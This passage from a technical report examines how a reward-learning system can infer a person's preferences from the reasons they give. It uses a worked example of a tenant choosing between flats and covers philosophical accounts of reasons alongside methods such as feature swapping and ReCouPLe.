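The second tenant's explanation is an ordinary one. Joseph Raz, in *Reasons*, argues that people who cite a reason normally cite only part of a "complete" reason and implicitly refer to the whole. The second tenant's complete reason would include the facts that A is quieter, that it is dry, and that the tenant works at home when they can. Raz adds that the speaker may be referring to a disjunction of complete reasons rather than to one in particular. That describes the learner's difficulty, because "it is quieter" could be part of a complete reason that includes dryness or of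 one that doesn't.

A complete reason ought to generalise better than the reason a person cites, because if everything in it also holds for another pair of flats, the preference should hold there too. But Raz says to take talk of completeness "with a pinch of salt", since people can always add something useful to an explanation. A learner that asked for the complete reason would therefore have no natural point at which to stop.

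Jonathan Dancy, a moral philosopher who argues that morality can do without general principles, separates considerations that favour an action from conditions that enable something else to favour it. If you have promised to do something, the promise favours doing it. The fact that nobody forced you to promise isn't a further reason to do it, but if someone had forced you, the promise might not be a reason either. 3:AM Magazine's interview with Dancy, *Ethics without principles*, also applies the distinction to belief, discussing enabling conditions that give people the right to believe something without being reasons to believe it. Dancy also recognises intensifiers and attenuators, which make a reason stronger or weaker. For example, a loud street strengthens a reason to install double glazing. Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, argues that these relations reduce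 to two, favouring and supplementing.

For the second tenant, dryness adds 6 to a flat's value and is also the condition for quietness to count. A and B are both dry, so the 6 cancels out when they are compared, but quietness still counts only because they are dry. The explanation therefore leaves out dryness as a shared feature, even though dryness determines where the explanation applies.

Raz would count the flat's dryness as part of the complete reason, but Dancy would call it an enabling condition, so a tenant could list every reason they had without mentioning it. "Do you have any other reasons?" is therefore a poor follow-up question, because the second tenant could honestly say no. Asking "Would you still care about noise if the flat were damp?" avoids this problem.

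### The additive fallacy

Moral philosophers have long argued by comparing two cases that differ in only one respect. The best-known example comes from a 1975 article by James Rachels and is retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath. Another man intends to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thinks the two men behave equally badly, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die. If most killings are worse than most cases of letting die, something else about them must make them worse.

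In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objects that Rachels's inference from no difference in one pair of cases to no difference anywhere relies on an unstated principle. The principle is that if a factor matters morally at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. Kagan traces it to the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. The learner needs the same principle to infer from a difference in one pair that there is a difference everywhere.

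One of Kagan's objections is that an equally good pair of cases could give the opposite result. If the inference were valid, the two pairs together would prove that killing both is and isn't worse than letting die. Hill offers such a pair in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*. A man is about to gas his young cousin for an inheritance when he notices an accidental leak that will kill the child anyway. In one version he stands by, and in the other he repairs the leak and then releases his own gas. Hill finds the second version worse, although the child dies by gas in both.

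Hill thinks one of the conflicting intuitions must be wrong, but he doesn't conclude that the method is faulty. He blames cases like Rachels's, which make different acts seem alike by drawing attention to luck. Defenders of Rachels reply that the news is full of horrible killings and rarely covers people who let others die, so we have learned to think of killing as worse. If Kagan's objection is right, both intuitions could be correct, because the same factor could matter in one setting and not in another.

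That is surely the right diagnosis of the second tenant, who isn't making a mistake by ignoring noise in a damp flat. But a learner that assumes a weighted sum must treat the inconsistency as random error. Suppose it watches this tenant choose many times between quiet and noisy flats that are otherwise identical, with half of the pairs dry and half damp. The best-fitting weight for quiet is about 1, which predicts that the tenant takes the quiet flat 73% of the time. The tenant actually takes it 95% of the time when the flats are dry and 50% when they are damp, so the prediction is wrong in both cases.

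Kagan also asks why the factors should add up rather than, say, multiply. The second tenant's reward includes such a product, since the value of quiet is 3 times the score for dryness, which is 1 if dry and 0 if damp.

### Ways of keeping the sum

Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, says that adding up reasons captures our sense that considerations pull in different directions when we deliberate, and that it would justify arguments from pairs of cases like Rachels's. It requires reasons to be separable, so that the weight of each one doesn't depend on which others are present.

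Keeling discusses an apparent counterexample from John Horty. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat more bearable. Suppose you should run if it is both hot and raining, or if it is neither, but not if it is only one of them. Give heat a weight h and rain a weight r, adding the weight when the factor is present and subtracting it when absent. Heat alone must then count against running, so h − r < 0, and so must rain alone, so r − h < 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 < 0, so no weights work.

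Defenders of the sum can reply that only ultimate reasons add up. Heat and rain might matter only because they would make the run uncomfortable, in which case the sum should include discomfort instead. The second tenant might likewise care about undisturbed evenings of work at home. A quiet, dry flat provides these and a quiet, damp one doesn't, so the sum works again if they are given a weight of 3. This defence seems reasonable, but the learner's argument still fails. The tenant mentioned quiet, and the learner would still have to find out why the tenant wanted it and which flats serve that purpose.

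Keeling's own objection is that adding up weights can't account for both cases where either of two reasons is enough and cases where both are needed. This is less of a problem for flats, because the reasons for choosing one have to outweigh the advantages of the rejected flat, which can differ each time, whereas in Keeling's model the threshold is fixed at zero. The large rent cut on flat D raised the threshold, so dryness and quiet were both necessary even though their weights hadn't changed.

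Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, defends sums by being more careful about what gets added. His example is a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if they are vicious. This seems to refute additivity, since happiness has no constant value to add. But Brown points out that the simple rule, on which the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y, is hopeless anyway. "X and X" means the same as X, so X would have to be worth twice as much as itself, and everything would have a value of zero. The rule goes wrong by counting whatever X and Y have in common twice. Brown's replacement is

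v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y or not X).

On this rule, the value of being dry and quiet is the value of being dry plus the value of being "quiet or damp". Every damp flat is "quiet or damp", even a noisy one, so the second value doesn't favour quiet damp flats over noisy damp ones. The second tenant's preferences therefore fit Brown's rule, as Kant's view does. Brown suggests that Kagan's target should have been called the "Naive Additive Fallacy".

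The learner could do something similar by giving a weight of 3 to the combined feature "dry and quiet" and no weight to quiet alone. With enough combined features, it could write any reward function for flats as a weighted sum. Additivity only becomes a substantial assumption once someone has fixed the list of features, and the feature the second tenant names in their explanation would be the wrong one to include.

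### Reasons for one thing rather than another

On the view behind the earlier example of the vegetable lasagna, the comparison is part of the reason itself. Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, defends a version of this view. According to a review of Snedegar's later book *Contrastive Reasons*, it implies that asking whether something is a reason for an option, with no alternative in mind, is a mistake. (This is a claim about what counts in favour of actions, and someone could accept it without thinking that all explanations are contrastive.)

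If that is right, "because it is quieter" states a reason for A rather than B, not an incomplete reason for A. But the view makes it harder to say what follows about other flats. Snedegar sees it as both an advantage and a serious problem that reasons relative to different sets of alternatives can be independent of one another. If they were completely independent, the learner could infer nothing about the choice between A and C from a reason for A rather than B.

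Snedegar limits this independence by tying reasons to objectives. Roughly, a consideration is a reason for one option rather than another if it helps the first promote some objective better than the second. How well a flat promotes undisturbed work doesn't depend on which flat it is compared with, so if a flat does better than B on this objective, and B does better than C, that flat also does better than C. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the view "moderate" because it allows such inferences from one set of alternatives to another. To infer a reward function from this, the learner would need to know all the tenant's objectives, how well each flat promotes them, and how the tenant trades them off. The explanation provides one comparison on one objective, and the tenant may not have named that objective.

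Not everyone thinks that values stay fixed in this way. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses Derek Parfit's puzzle about adding people to a world when their lives are worth living but less good than everyone else's. Nobody is worse off. Parfit called the resulting inequality a bad feature of the new world, but denied that it made that world worse than the original. If the same inequality would make it worse than some other world, then how much a feature counts depends on the alternative. This is a more serious difficulty than the second tenant presents. Their concern for quiet depends on whether the same flat is dry, so a function that scores each flat separately can represent that concern. If the concern depended on the other flat in the comparison, no such function could represent it, and the tenant's preferences might even form a cycle.

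### Preferences with other things equal

Another approach treats the explanation as evidence of a general preference that holds when everything else is equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the logic of such preferences to Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963. Von Wright analysed a preference for one state of affairs over another in terms of the changes a person would choose. Someone who prefers quiet to a short commute would give up the short commute if they had both and had to lose one. They would choose quiet if they had neither and could gain one, and if they had only quiet, they wouldn't swap it for a short commute.

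Von Wright also held that a preference must survive any change in other circumstances, as long as the change affects both sides equally. He called this principle amplification. In symbols, if p is preferred to q, then for any unrelated r,

(p and r) is preferred to (q and r), and (p and not r) is preferred to (q and not r).

Let p be quiet, q a short commute and r dryness. Since the balcony is worthless to both tenants, they are choosing between quiet with a long commute (A) and noise with a short one (B). The first tenant prefers quiet by 1 whether the flats are dry or damp, and so prefers quiet to a short commute in von Wright's sense. The second prefers quiet by 1 if the flats are dry but the short commute by 2 if they are damp, and so has no general preference between quiet and a short commute. The second tenant also doesn't prefer quiet to noise in general, because in a damp flat they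 are indifferent between the two. They can truthfully explain their choice of A by its quietness, but it would be false for them to say "I prefer quiet flats, other things being equal".

People often mean something weaker by "other things being equal". Someone who says they prefer red wine to white doesn't prefer poisoned red wine, and wouldn't think this refuted their claim. The encyclopedia distinguishes "all else being equal" from "all else being normal". If the second tenant takes it for granted that flats are dry, "I prefer quiet flats" is true in the latter sense. The learner would then need to know what the tenant considers normal, just as it did when working out why they had cited one difference rather than another.

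Computer scientists can write such conditions down as a conditional preference network, or CP-net. Each feature has a table showing which of its values the person prefers, and an arrow from one feature to another means that preferences about the second depend on the first. The second tenant's network would have an arrow from dryness to noise. Building the network takes much less work than ranking every possible flat, because it leaves out dependencies that don't exist. But somebody has to supply the arrows, and a person who explains a choice with "because it is quieter" hasn't supplied one.

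Other-things-equal preferences also leave out how much someone values each feature. Suppose the learner knows that a tenant prefers quiet to noise and a short commute to a long one, in each case with everything else equal. It can't tell whether they prefer A or B, because the flats differ in both respects. In *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996), Sven Ove Hansson derives other-things-equal preferences from preferences between complete alternatives. The learner has to go in the opposite direction, where there is usually more than one answer. A tenant who values quiet at 1 and a short commute at 2 would have the same two other-things-equal preferences as the first tenant, but would choose B.

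### Partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to build a full reward function from fragments like these. In a 2019 post, *Partial preferences and models*, he describes a partial preference as a comparison between situations that a person imagines as differing in a few "foreground" variables. Everything else is in the background, and the preference holds whatever the background is. When you decide whether to walk or run home, your tiredness might be in the foreground, and the GDP of Sweden and the position of the Voyager 2 spacecraft in the background.

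Armstrong adds that background variables are irrelevant only within a "reasonable range". For example, the position of Voyager 2 normally doesn't affect how you walk, but it would if the probe were about to land on your head. For the second tenant, noise is in the foreground and dryness is in the background, and damp is outside the reasonable range. Armstrong says people's sense of that range is usually implicit and sometimes wrong, so the tenant may never have thought about when their preference for quiet stops applying.

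Armstrong soon revised the definition because it could compare only two values at a time, so it couldn't express "the more people smile, the better". *Toy model piece #4* (September 2019) uses a rule that turns each situation in a set into a worse one. He interprets the rule as the "key difference in features that causes the difference in world-rankings", which is close to what a preference explanation cites. For both tenants the rule replaces quiet with noise, but it applies to all quiet flats for the first tenant and only to dry, quiet ones for the second. The explanation gives the learner the rule but not the set of flats it applies to.

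Even with the set, the learner would need a way to compare flats that the rule doesn't connect. An earlier version of the proposal, *Toy model piece #1*, arranges situations in chains from worst to best, spaces them evenly, and centres each chain on zero. For the first tenant's preference for quiet, this gives every quiet flat a score of 1 and every noisy flat a score of −1. A quiet, damp flat then beats a noisy, dry one, although they are worth 3 and 6 to the tenant when both have a long commute. A reader of the post raised the same problem with a more troubling example. One person might have separate preferences about life in extreme poverty and life with every need met, and the method would give the two lives the same average score.

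Armstrong intended to combine many partial preferences, which would help. Suppose the learner treats dryness the same way and adds the scores. The quiet, damp flat and the noisy, dry flat now both score 0, which is better but still wrong, because the learner doesn't know that dryness matters twice as much as quiet. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes his wider plan, which also sorts preferences by level so that people's preferences about their own preferences can guide how the rest are combined. That might settle some conflicts, but somebody still has to say how strong each preference is.

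In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong suggests eliciting partial preferences with brief descriptions of hypothetical situations. Such descriptions would be an easy way to find out how far a stated reason extends. After hearing "because it is quieter", the learner could ask which flat the tenant would take if both were damp. The first tenant would probably say A and the second B. Four yes-or-no features give only 16 possible flats, so there are at most 15 independent differences in value to learn. With twenty features there are more than a million possible flats, and the learner would have to guess which conditions were worth asking about.

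## What a learner may conclude from features left unmentioned

A learner has to ask many questions to find out how widely each reason applies, so several researchers have tried to learn more from the reasons people have already given, particularly from what those reasons leave out.

The difference reading draws no conclusion about features that the tenant doesn't mention. A stronger interpretation, the exhaustive reading, treats all of them as irrelevant. (The calculations about flats in this section are again this report's own.)

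### Swapping the unmentioned features

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, by Andi Peng and colleagues, turns the exhaustive reading into an algorithm:

1. Ask someone which of two options they prefer, and which features were important for the decision.
2. Treat every feature they don't mention as irrelevant.
3. Copy the pair, exchange the two options' values on one or more of the irrelevant features, and keep the original verdict.
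4. Do this for every combination of irrelevant features, and train the reward function on all the pairs.

The tenant mentions only quiet when comparing A and B. Both flats are dry, so exchanging dryness changes nothing, and only the commute and the balcony are left to consider.

| Features exchanged | A's new worth | B's new worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8 |
| Balcony | 9 | 8 |
| Commute | 11 | 6 |
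| Commute and balcony | 11 | 6 |

The tenant would prefer the first flat in every row, so all three copies are labelled correctly. They also remove the credit that the balcony wrongly got from the choice alone. Averaged over the four pairs, the learner's first training step still raises the weight on quiet to 0.5, but it leaves the weights on the balcony and the commute at zero instead of 0.5 and −0.5, because each feature is now as common among the rejected flats as among the preferred ones.

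Zero is the right weight for the balcony. It is also an improvement for the commute, but the true weight is 2, and more training on these four pairs will never raise it. The labels themselves don't imply that the commute is worthless. Together, they imply only that quiet outweighs the other two features combined:

w_quiet > |w_commute| + |w_balcony|.

This is true of the tenant, since 3 is more than 2. The error comes from fitting weights to pairs in which the commute favors each option equally often.

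Peng and colleagues also describe a bolder version of the algorithm, which assumes that the unmentioned features are irrelevant in general and so lets them take any value in either option. The version they use assumes that the features are irrelevant only "in this specific context, for these specific values". They chose it because it is more cautious, but didn't compare the two.

For the flats, the bolder version would be a serious mistake, because dryness matters more to the tenant than anything else. One of its new pairs makes A damp and leaves B dry, so that A is worth 3 and B is worth 8, but the pair is still labelled as a preference for A. Three unmentioned yes-or-no features in each flat allow 64 pairs, and the label is false in the 16 where A is damp and B is dry. A learner that starts with every weight at zero and trains on all 64 pairs will leave the weight on dryness at zero.

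### When a swap is safe

Suppose the cited difference adds c to the chosen option's lead, and all the other differences add u in total, with disadvantages counted as negative. The lead is c + u before the learner swaps the uncited features and c − u afterwards. The label therefore stays true if

c > u.

In other words, the cited difference must outweigh the net effect of the swapped features. For A and B, c is 3 and u is −2, so the swap increases A's lead from 1 to 5 by giving A what had been B's only advantage.

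Uncited features that favour the chosen option can mislead the learner. Suppose flat F is dry and quiet and has a short commute but no balcony, while flat G is dry and has none of the other features. F is worth 11 and G is worth 6. The tenant picks F "because of the short commute". This reason is true, since the commute adds 2 to F's lead, but quiet adds 3. If the learner treats quiet as irrelevant and exchanges it between the flats, F drops to 8 and G rises to 9, so the label becomes false. The new pair is the same as B and A, except that A also has a balcony, which adds no value. The learner is therefore training on the claim that the tenant prefers B to A, when the tenant prefers A.

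Speakers tend to cite rare features. In a city where most flats are quiet and few are near the office, a fully cooperative tenant who values both quiet and a short commute may therefore mention only the commute. A learner who assumes the tenant named every feature that mattered would wrongly conclude that the tenant doesn't value quiet.

The algorithm makes every possible swap, which requires a stronger condition. The learner may exchange one of the chosen option's advantages while leaving its disadvantages in place, so all the labels are true only if the cited difference is larger than the sum of the sizes of all the uncited differences. Take the tenant's preference for A over the damp, noisy flat D. If the tenant says "because it is dry", every swap is safe, since dryness is worth 6 and quiet and the commute are worth only 5 together. If they say "because it is quieter", which is also true,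 exchanging dryness alone leaves A worth 3 and D worth 8, so the learner trains on a false label that A is better.

### When silence means no

Linguists have studied a similar inference in ordinary answers. If Ann asks who passed the exam and Bob says "John and Mary", she will usually conclude that nobody else did. If she asks who has a light and Bob says "John", she won't conclude that John is the only one. Schulz and van Rooij (2005), in *Pragmatic Meaning and Non-monotonic Reasoning*, argue that the difference depends on what the questioner wants to know, and Ann needs only one person with a light. They also argue that the inference from silence holds only if the speaker knows the full answer and isn't holding back anything relevant. If Bob doesn't know the full answer, his silence about Peter shows only that he doesn't know whether Peter passed.

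Someone who casually asks "why did you take A?" often wants only a reason that makes sense of the choice, so the tenant gives one and stops. Peng and colleagues ask people to describe what features were important for the decision, which is more like asking for a complete list. It is therefore more reasonable to assume that unmentioned features were unimportant when people answer this question than when they volunteer reasons.

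Even a complete answer may cover less than the learner assumes. In another of Schulz and van Rooij's examples, Mr. Smith asks who was at yesterday's meeting, and an employee answers "John and Mary". Smith may conclude that none of his other employees were there, but he can't conclude anything about people from other companies. An answer about A and B could likewise be complete for the features on which the flats differ and give the learner no information about dryness. This supports Peng and colleagues' choice of the cautious version.

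The question "why A rather than B?" is also only about what favours A. A complete answer would then mean that nothing else favoured A, though something might still have favoured B. On this interpretation, the learner can correctly infer that a balcony isn't an advantage and that a short commute isn't a disadvantage. Every swap is also safe, because swapping uncited features can't hurt the winner if none of them favoured it. So the labels in the table hold because quiet really was A's only advantage, whether or not the commute mattered, whereas F had two advantages and the tenant mentioned only one.

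Perhaps "because it is quieter" implies only that no unmentioned advantage mattered more. Similarly, when Ann asks Bob what cards he had in a poker game and he says "two aces", he implies that he had nothing else that would improve the hand, but he may well have had a seven and a nine. This weaker interpretation would have ruled out the reason given for F over G, but it doesn't make swaps safe in general, because several small advantages can add up. If the cited difference contributes 3 and two others contribute 2 each, swapping the two others turns a lead of 7 into a deficit of 1.

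### Tests of the swapping algorithm

Besides using swaps, Peng and colleagues ask people to compare options one feature at a time. For the flats, they might ask whether the tenant prefers A's commute or B's. The tenant would say B's, which reveals an opposing feature that the tenant's reason left out. The reward is trained on a weighted average of two losses, one for comparisons of whole options and one for comparisons of features.

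In the first test, a simulated person chose between mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. The researchers varied whether one, three or all six features affected the reward. The full method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. Feature comparisons and swapping each helped on its own.

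However, the simulated person always named the features that mattered according to the true reward. Anything left out was irrelevant, so the setup guaranteed that every swap was safe, and even the bolder version would have produced true labels. The test shows how much a learner gains when the exhaustive reading is correct, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

A second test used descriptions that real people had written about flights, such as wanting "the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each one into a list of which of eight features were relevant. Averaged over 20 reward functions, the full method again beat learning from choices alone. This test is the more informative of the two because the writers could leave features out, but they were describing reward functions that researchers had generated at random.

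The third test was a study with 36 people in three groups of 12, each given a different kind of question. They learned to read a table of mushroom rewards, calculated how tasty each mushroom was, and then answered 30 questions. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared their features, and the last also described which features were important. Rewards trained on the last group's answers were the most accurate, especially when few features mattered.

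People in that group didn't report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, although with 12 people per group the study could have missed a moderate difference. More importantly, the participants were applying preferences the researchers had given them. Someone with the reward table in front of them can easily list every feature that counts, but the tenant, who has no such table, may not think of dryness at all when both flats are dry.

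### Softer versions of the exhaustive reading

The idea that a person's explanation shows what a learner can ignore is older than this algorithm. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people marked the parts of an image that mattered for a decision. The method then blurred the rest and trained the model to give the same answer despite the blurring.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) compares a strict and a lenient way of ignoring irrelevant measurements. A language model read an instruction to a robot arm, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and listed which of 19 measurements of the scene were relevant. The strict method set all the others to zero. The lenient method added random noise to them and penalised the learner if the reward changed. When the list was correct, both methods beat a learner that ignored nothing. The language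 model's lists contained errors, and with these the strict method did poorly, probably because it discarded measurements that mattered. The lenient method still did well, since strong enough evidence from demonstrations could outweigh the penalty.

A tenant's reason is riskier to use in this way than an instruction. An instruction to stay away from the laptop describes all or most of the robot's task, but a tenant's reason for choosing a flat describes only what distinguished it from the other option. Adding noise to every unmentioned feature would again teach the learner to ignore dryness, though less strongly.

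General knowledge could prevent some of these mistakes. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asks a language model ten times whether each feature is relevant to the task. If most of the answers are no, the learner starts with an assumption about that feature's weight, and the more the answers agree, the stronger the assumption. The model's answers would presumably be that damp matters to people choosing a flat, even if this tenant never mentions it.

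### Learning from the named difference alone

Other methods stay closer to the difference reading. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people add a comment when they choose between two clips of a robot moving through a corridor. A language model identifies which features the comment mentions, such as speed or distance from people, and whether the person approved of them. The method then finds the moments in the clip where each feature was highest or lowest, and raises or lowers the reward for those moments. It infers nothing about features the comment doesn't mention. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains the reward model to predict both which clip people preferred and the reasons they gave.

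In the flats example, the simplest method of this kind would raise the weight on quiet more than the choice alone does, and otherwise learn from the choice as before. This avoids the false labels that swapping produced for F and G, but it would not correct the balcony's undeserved credit or the commute's negative weight.

Theory suggests that a named difference can still be extremely informative. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, study a learner that classifies examples and justifies each answer with an earlier example. If it calls an animal a zebra, for example, it must cite an earlier zebra. If the animal is actually a horse, the teacher says so and names a feature that separates the two animals, such as the horse's lack of stripes. They construct a problem where a learner given such features makes at most one mistake,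 while no learner given only the right answers can guarantee any limit on its mistakes.

The guarantee depends on knowing which kinds of teacher are possible, including how they choose the feature. The paper also shows that a teacher can give features that are true but so unhelpful that the learner does no better than with the answers alone. Its numbers don't apply to the tenant, who is trading features off against each other rather than classifying single objects, but what the learner can conclude still depends on the teacher's habits. The difference reading is safe because it assumes nothing about those habits, and for the same reason the learner can't use it to interpret the missing balcony.

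### Splitting the reward along the stated reason

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes ReCouPLe, a method that learns from what a reason leaves unmentioned without requiring a list of features. This fits Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's suggestion to use reasons as weak supervision, since people can give a reason without anyone specifying every relevant feature in advance.

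A neural network converts each clip of a robot's behaviour into a vector φ. A language model, which training leaves unchanged, converts a description of the task into a vector θ and the stated reason into a vector ψ. The reward is the inner product φ·θ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

This also splits the reward into r∥ = φ∥·θ, which the reason explains, and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ, which it doesn't. To apply this to the flats, let φ be a flat's list of features, θ the tenant's weights, and ψ a vector that points along quiet. (In ReCouPLe the network learns φ and θ stays fixed, while here the features are fixed and the learner adjusts the weights, but the formulas are the same.)

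| | Along the reason (r∥) | Remainder (r⊥) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 3 | 6 |
| Flat B | 0 | 8 |
| A's lead | 3 | −2 |

Δ∥ and Δ⊥ are the two leads in the bottom row, called c and u in the safe-swap condition. Training minimises a sum of losses. The first, −log σ(Δ∥), is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied to the reason's part alone, so it pushes the model to explain the preference by the stated reason. Another term penalises the model if r∥ makes up more than a set share of the reward, which stops the model from putting the whole reward in r∥. The two variants of ReCouPLe differ in how they treat the remainder.

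The equality variant adds the loss (Δ⊥)², which is zero only if the remainders are equal. For A and B, dryness cancels and Δ⊥ is w_balcony − w_commute, so this variant pushes the balcony and the commute towards equal weights. Their true weights are 0 and 2. A learner that gave them equal weights would predict that the tenant is indifferent between a short commute and a balcony, but the tenant would choose the commute 88% of the time. The result is worse for F and G, because quiet is the only difference that the tenant didn't cite and the loss therefore pushes its weight to zero.

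The inequality variant allows the remainders to differ, as long as the reason's part has the larger lead. The paper writes its loss with exponentials, but for a pair where the person preferred the first option it simplifies to

−log σ(Δ∥ − Δ⊥) − log σ(Δ∥ + Δ⊥).

The first term rewards the model for making Δ∥ greater than Δ⊥, which is the safe-swap condition, c > u. Δ∥ − Δ⊥ is the lead after exchanging every uncited feature, so this term is exactly the ordinary loss on the fully swapped pair, where A is worth 11 and B is worth 6. The second term is the ordinary loss on the original pair. For the flats, the inequality variant therefore does much the same as Peng and colleagues' algorithm, but without constructing the swapped options. That is an advantage for a chatbot because, as Peng and colleagues point out, it is hard to exchange a quality such as toxicity between two pieces of text.

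The inequality variant also fails in the same case. After hearing that the tenant took F "because of the short commute", it pushes the commute's weight above quiet's, which is wrong but less damaging than pushing quiet's weight to zero.

### Why each variant wins on a different test

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested ReCouPLe on simulated robots. In one set of tasks, the robot had to move the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it in a bin. The reason given for each preference was always that the cube was larger. The researchers then swapped the colours and checked how often the learned reward favoured the right behaviour.

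In another set of tasks, a robot pushed a puck towards a goal, with or without a wall in the way. During training, the background colour showed which clip was better, and the researchers reversed this link for the test. These tasks had four or five possible reasons, such as "pushes puck closer to goal".

| Accuracy after the swap | Picking up the larger cube | Pushing | Pushing past a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
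| Choices alone, one task | 54% | 23% | 11% |
| Choices alone, two tasks | 60% | 37% | 23% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 82% | 71% | 76% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 63% | 79% | 90% |

The cube results suggest that much of the improvement comes from inferring that unmentioned features didn't matter. Telling the model that size mattered helped little unless the method also stopped colour from explaining the choice. The researchers tried a method adapted from Peng and colleagues', which trains the model to recognise the stated reason but doesn't restrict the remainder. It reached 62% on picking up the cube, hardly better than training on choices alone. Without its restriction on the remainder, ReCouPLe's average accuracy after the colour swap fell from 87% to 73%.

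The equality variant suits the cubes because its assumption is nearly true there. The two clips in a pair differ in size, which is the reason given for the preference, and in colour, which has no value, so the remainders should be equal. In the pushing tasks, the worse clip is worse in several ways, and the reason covers only one of them. Forcing the remainders to be equal then penalises the model for representing real differences, which the inequality variant allows. The researchers give the same explanation for when each variant works better.

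That explanation is plausible, but the two sets of tasks differ in more than the number of reasons. Another result also fits it less well. In a third experiment, which also had varied reasons and clips of uneven quality, the researchers tested the reward on a task that hadn't appeared in training. The equality variant was right 66% of the time and the inequality variant 63%, compared with 55% for choices alone. However, a robot trained on the inequality variant's reward did slightly better than one trained on the equality variant's.

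The inequality variant's 63% on the cubes is also lower than the flats example would suggest. If size and colour were separate entries in a fixed list, the variant's loss would amount to training on the colour-swapped pair, and it should have passed the test easily. But ReCouPLe's network has to learn what to put along the direction of the reason, and nothing in a single task stops it from putting redness there. A second task where the larger cube is blue makes that harder but evidently not impossible. The safe-swap condition therefore describes what the loss requires, but doesn't establish that a network will use the intended feature to satisfy it.

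ReCouPLe doesn't need a reason for every choice. Its equality variant still scored 78% on picking up the cube when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. Replacing the single stock reason with 16 paraphrases, including "smaller cube is not picked", raised that variant's accuracy from 82% to 87%.

All of these reasons were synthetic, and the researchers list noisy or costly human reasons as a limitation. For the cubes, the stated reason was the complete reason, as it was when the simulated person named mushroom features. For the pushing tasks, a program chose a reason at random, favouring components of the reward that contributed more to the preferred clip's lead. A tenant who chose reasons by the same formula would explain preferring F to G by quiet 68% of the time, by the commute 25% of the time, and by dryness or the balcony the remaining 7%, although those two are the same in both flats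 and so can't explain the preference. The pushing tests therefore include some speakers who leave out the main reason, but none who leave it out because it is common.

A learner that isn't sure a swap is safe could show the tenant the swapped pair instead of labelling it itself. After the tenant picks F for its short commute, the learner could ask whether they would rather have a noisy flat with a short commute or a quiet one with a long commute. The tenant would choose the quiet flat 73% of the time, so even this answer would sometimes mislead the learner. To weigh the answer against the original reason, the learner would need to know how likely the tenant was to mention the commute if quiet mattered more to them.

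## Modelling the explanation as a choice of words

When the tenant takes F over G "because of the short commute", the learner still has to work out whether the commute or quiet matters more to them. That depends on what the tenant would have said in each case. The selection reading keeps the difference reading's minimal claim, that the cited difference counted in favour of the chosen option, and adds a model of why the speaker cited that difference and not another:

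P(weights | choice, words) ∝ P(weights) × P(choice | weights) × P(words | weights, choice).

The first factor is what the learner believed beforehand, and the second is the Bradley–Terry probability. A learner that hears no reasons uses only these two. The third factor is the speaker model, the probability that someone with those weights who made that choice would explain it in these words. (The calculations about flats in this section are this report's own.)

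Both simpler readings are special cases. The difference reading gives the third factor the same value for all weights under which the cited feature counted in favour, and zero for the rest. The exhaustive reading sets it to one if only the cited features mattered, and to zero otherwise.

### Two hypotheses about the tenant

Suppose the learner has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, which it considers equally likely. Under H1, which is true, quiet is worth 3 and a short commute 2. Under H2, quiet is worth 2 and a short commute 3. F leads G by 5 under both, so the tenant picks F more than 99% of the time either way, and the learner can tell the hypotheses apart only from the words of the explanation.

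One possible speaker model is a softmax over contributions, the kind of formula that generated some of ReCouPLe's training reasons. The probability of citing a feature is proportional to e raised to the amount the feature adds to F's lead. With two candidates, the tenant cites the commute with probability σ(w_commute − w_quiet), which is 0.27 under H1 and 0.73 under H2. Hearing "because of the short commute" therefore raises the learner's probability for H2 from 0.5 to 0.73. The same expression gives the probability that the tenant would choose a noisy flat with a short commute over an otherwise identical quiet flat with a long one. If people chose reasons this way, each reason would be as informative as an extra comparison, without the learner having to ask for one.

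But speakers also favour rare features. Suppose 20% of flats in the city have a short commute and 80% are quiet. As a toy rule, assume the tenant cites each feature with probability proportional to its contribution times its rarity (the share of flats that lack it). Under H1, the commute scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and quiet scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the tenant cites the commute 73% of the time. Under H2, the scores are 2.4 and 0.4, and the tenant cites it 86% of the time. The remark now raises the probability of H2 only to 0.54, because the tenant would probably have said the same thing either way.

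No experiment has established the toy rule, and it differs from the softmax in two respects, so it helps to see several rules together.

| How the tenant picks a reason | Cites commute under H1 | Cites commute under H2 | H2 after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any true reason, at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Softmax over contributions | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| In proportion to contribution | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
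| In proportion to contribution × rarity | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
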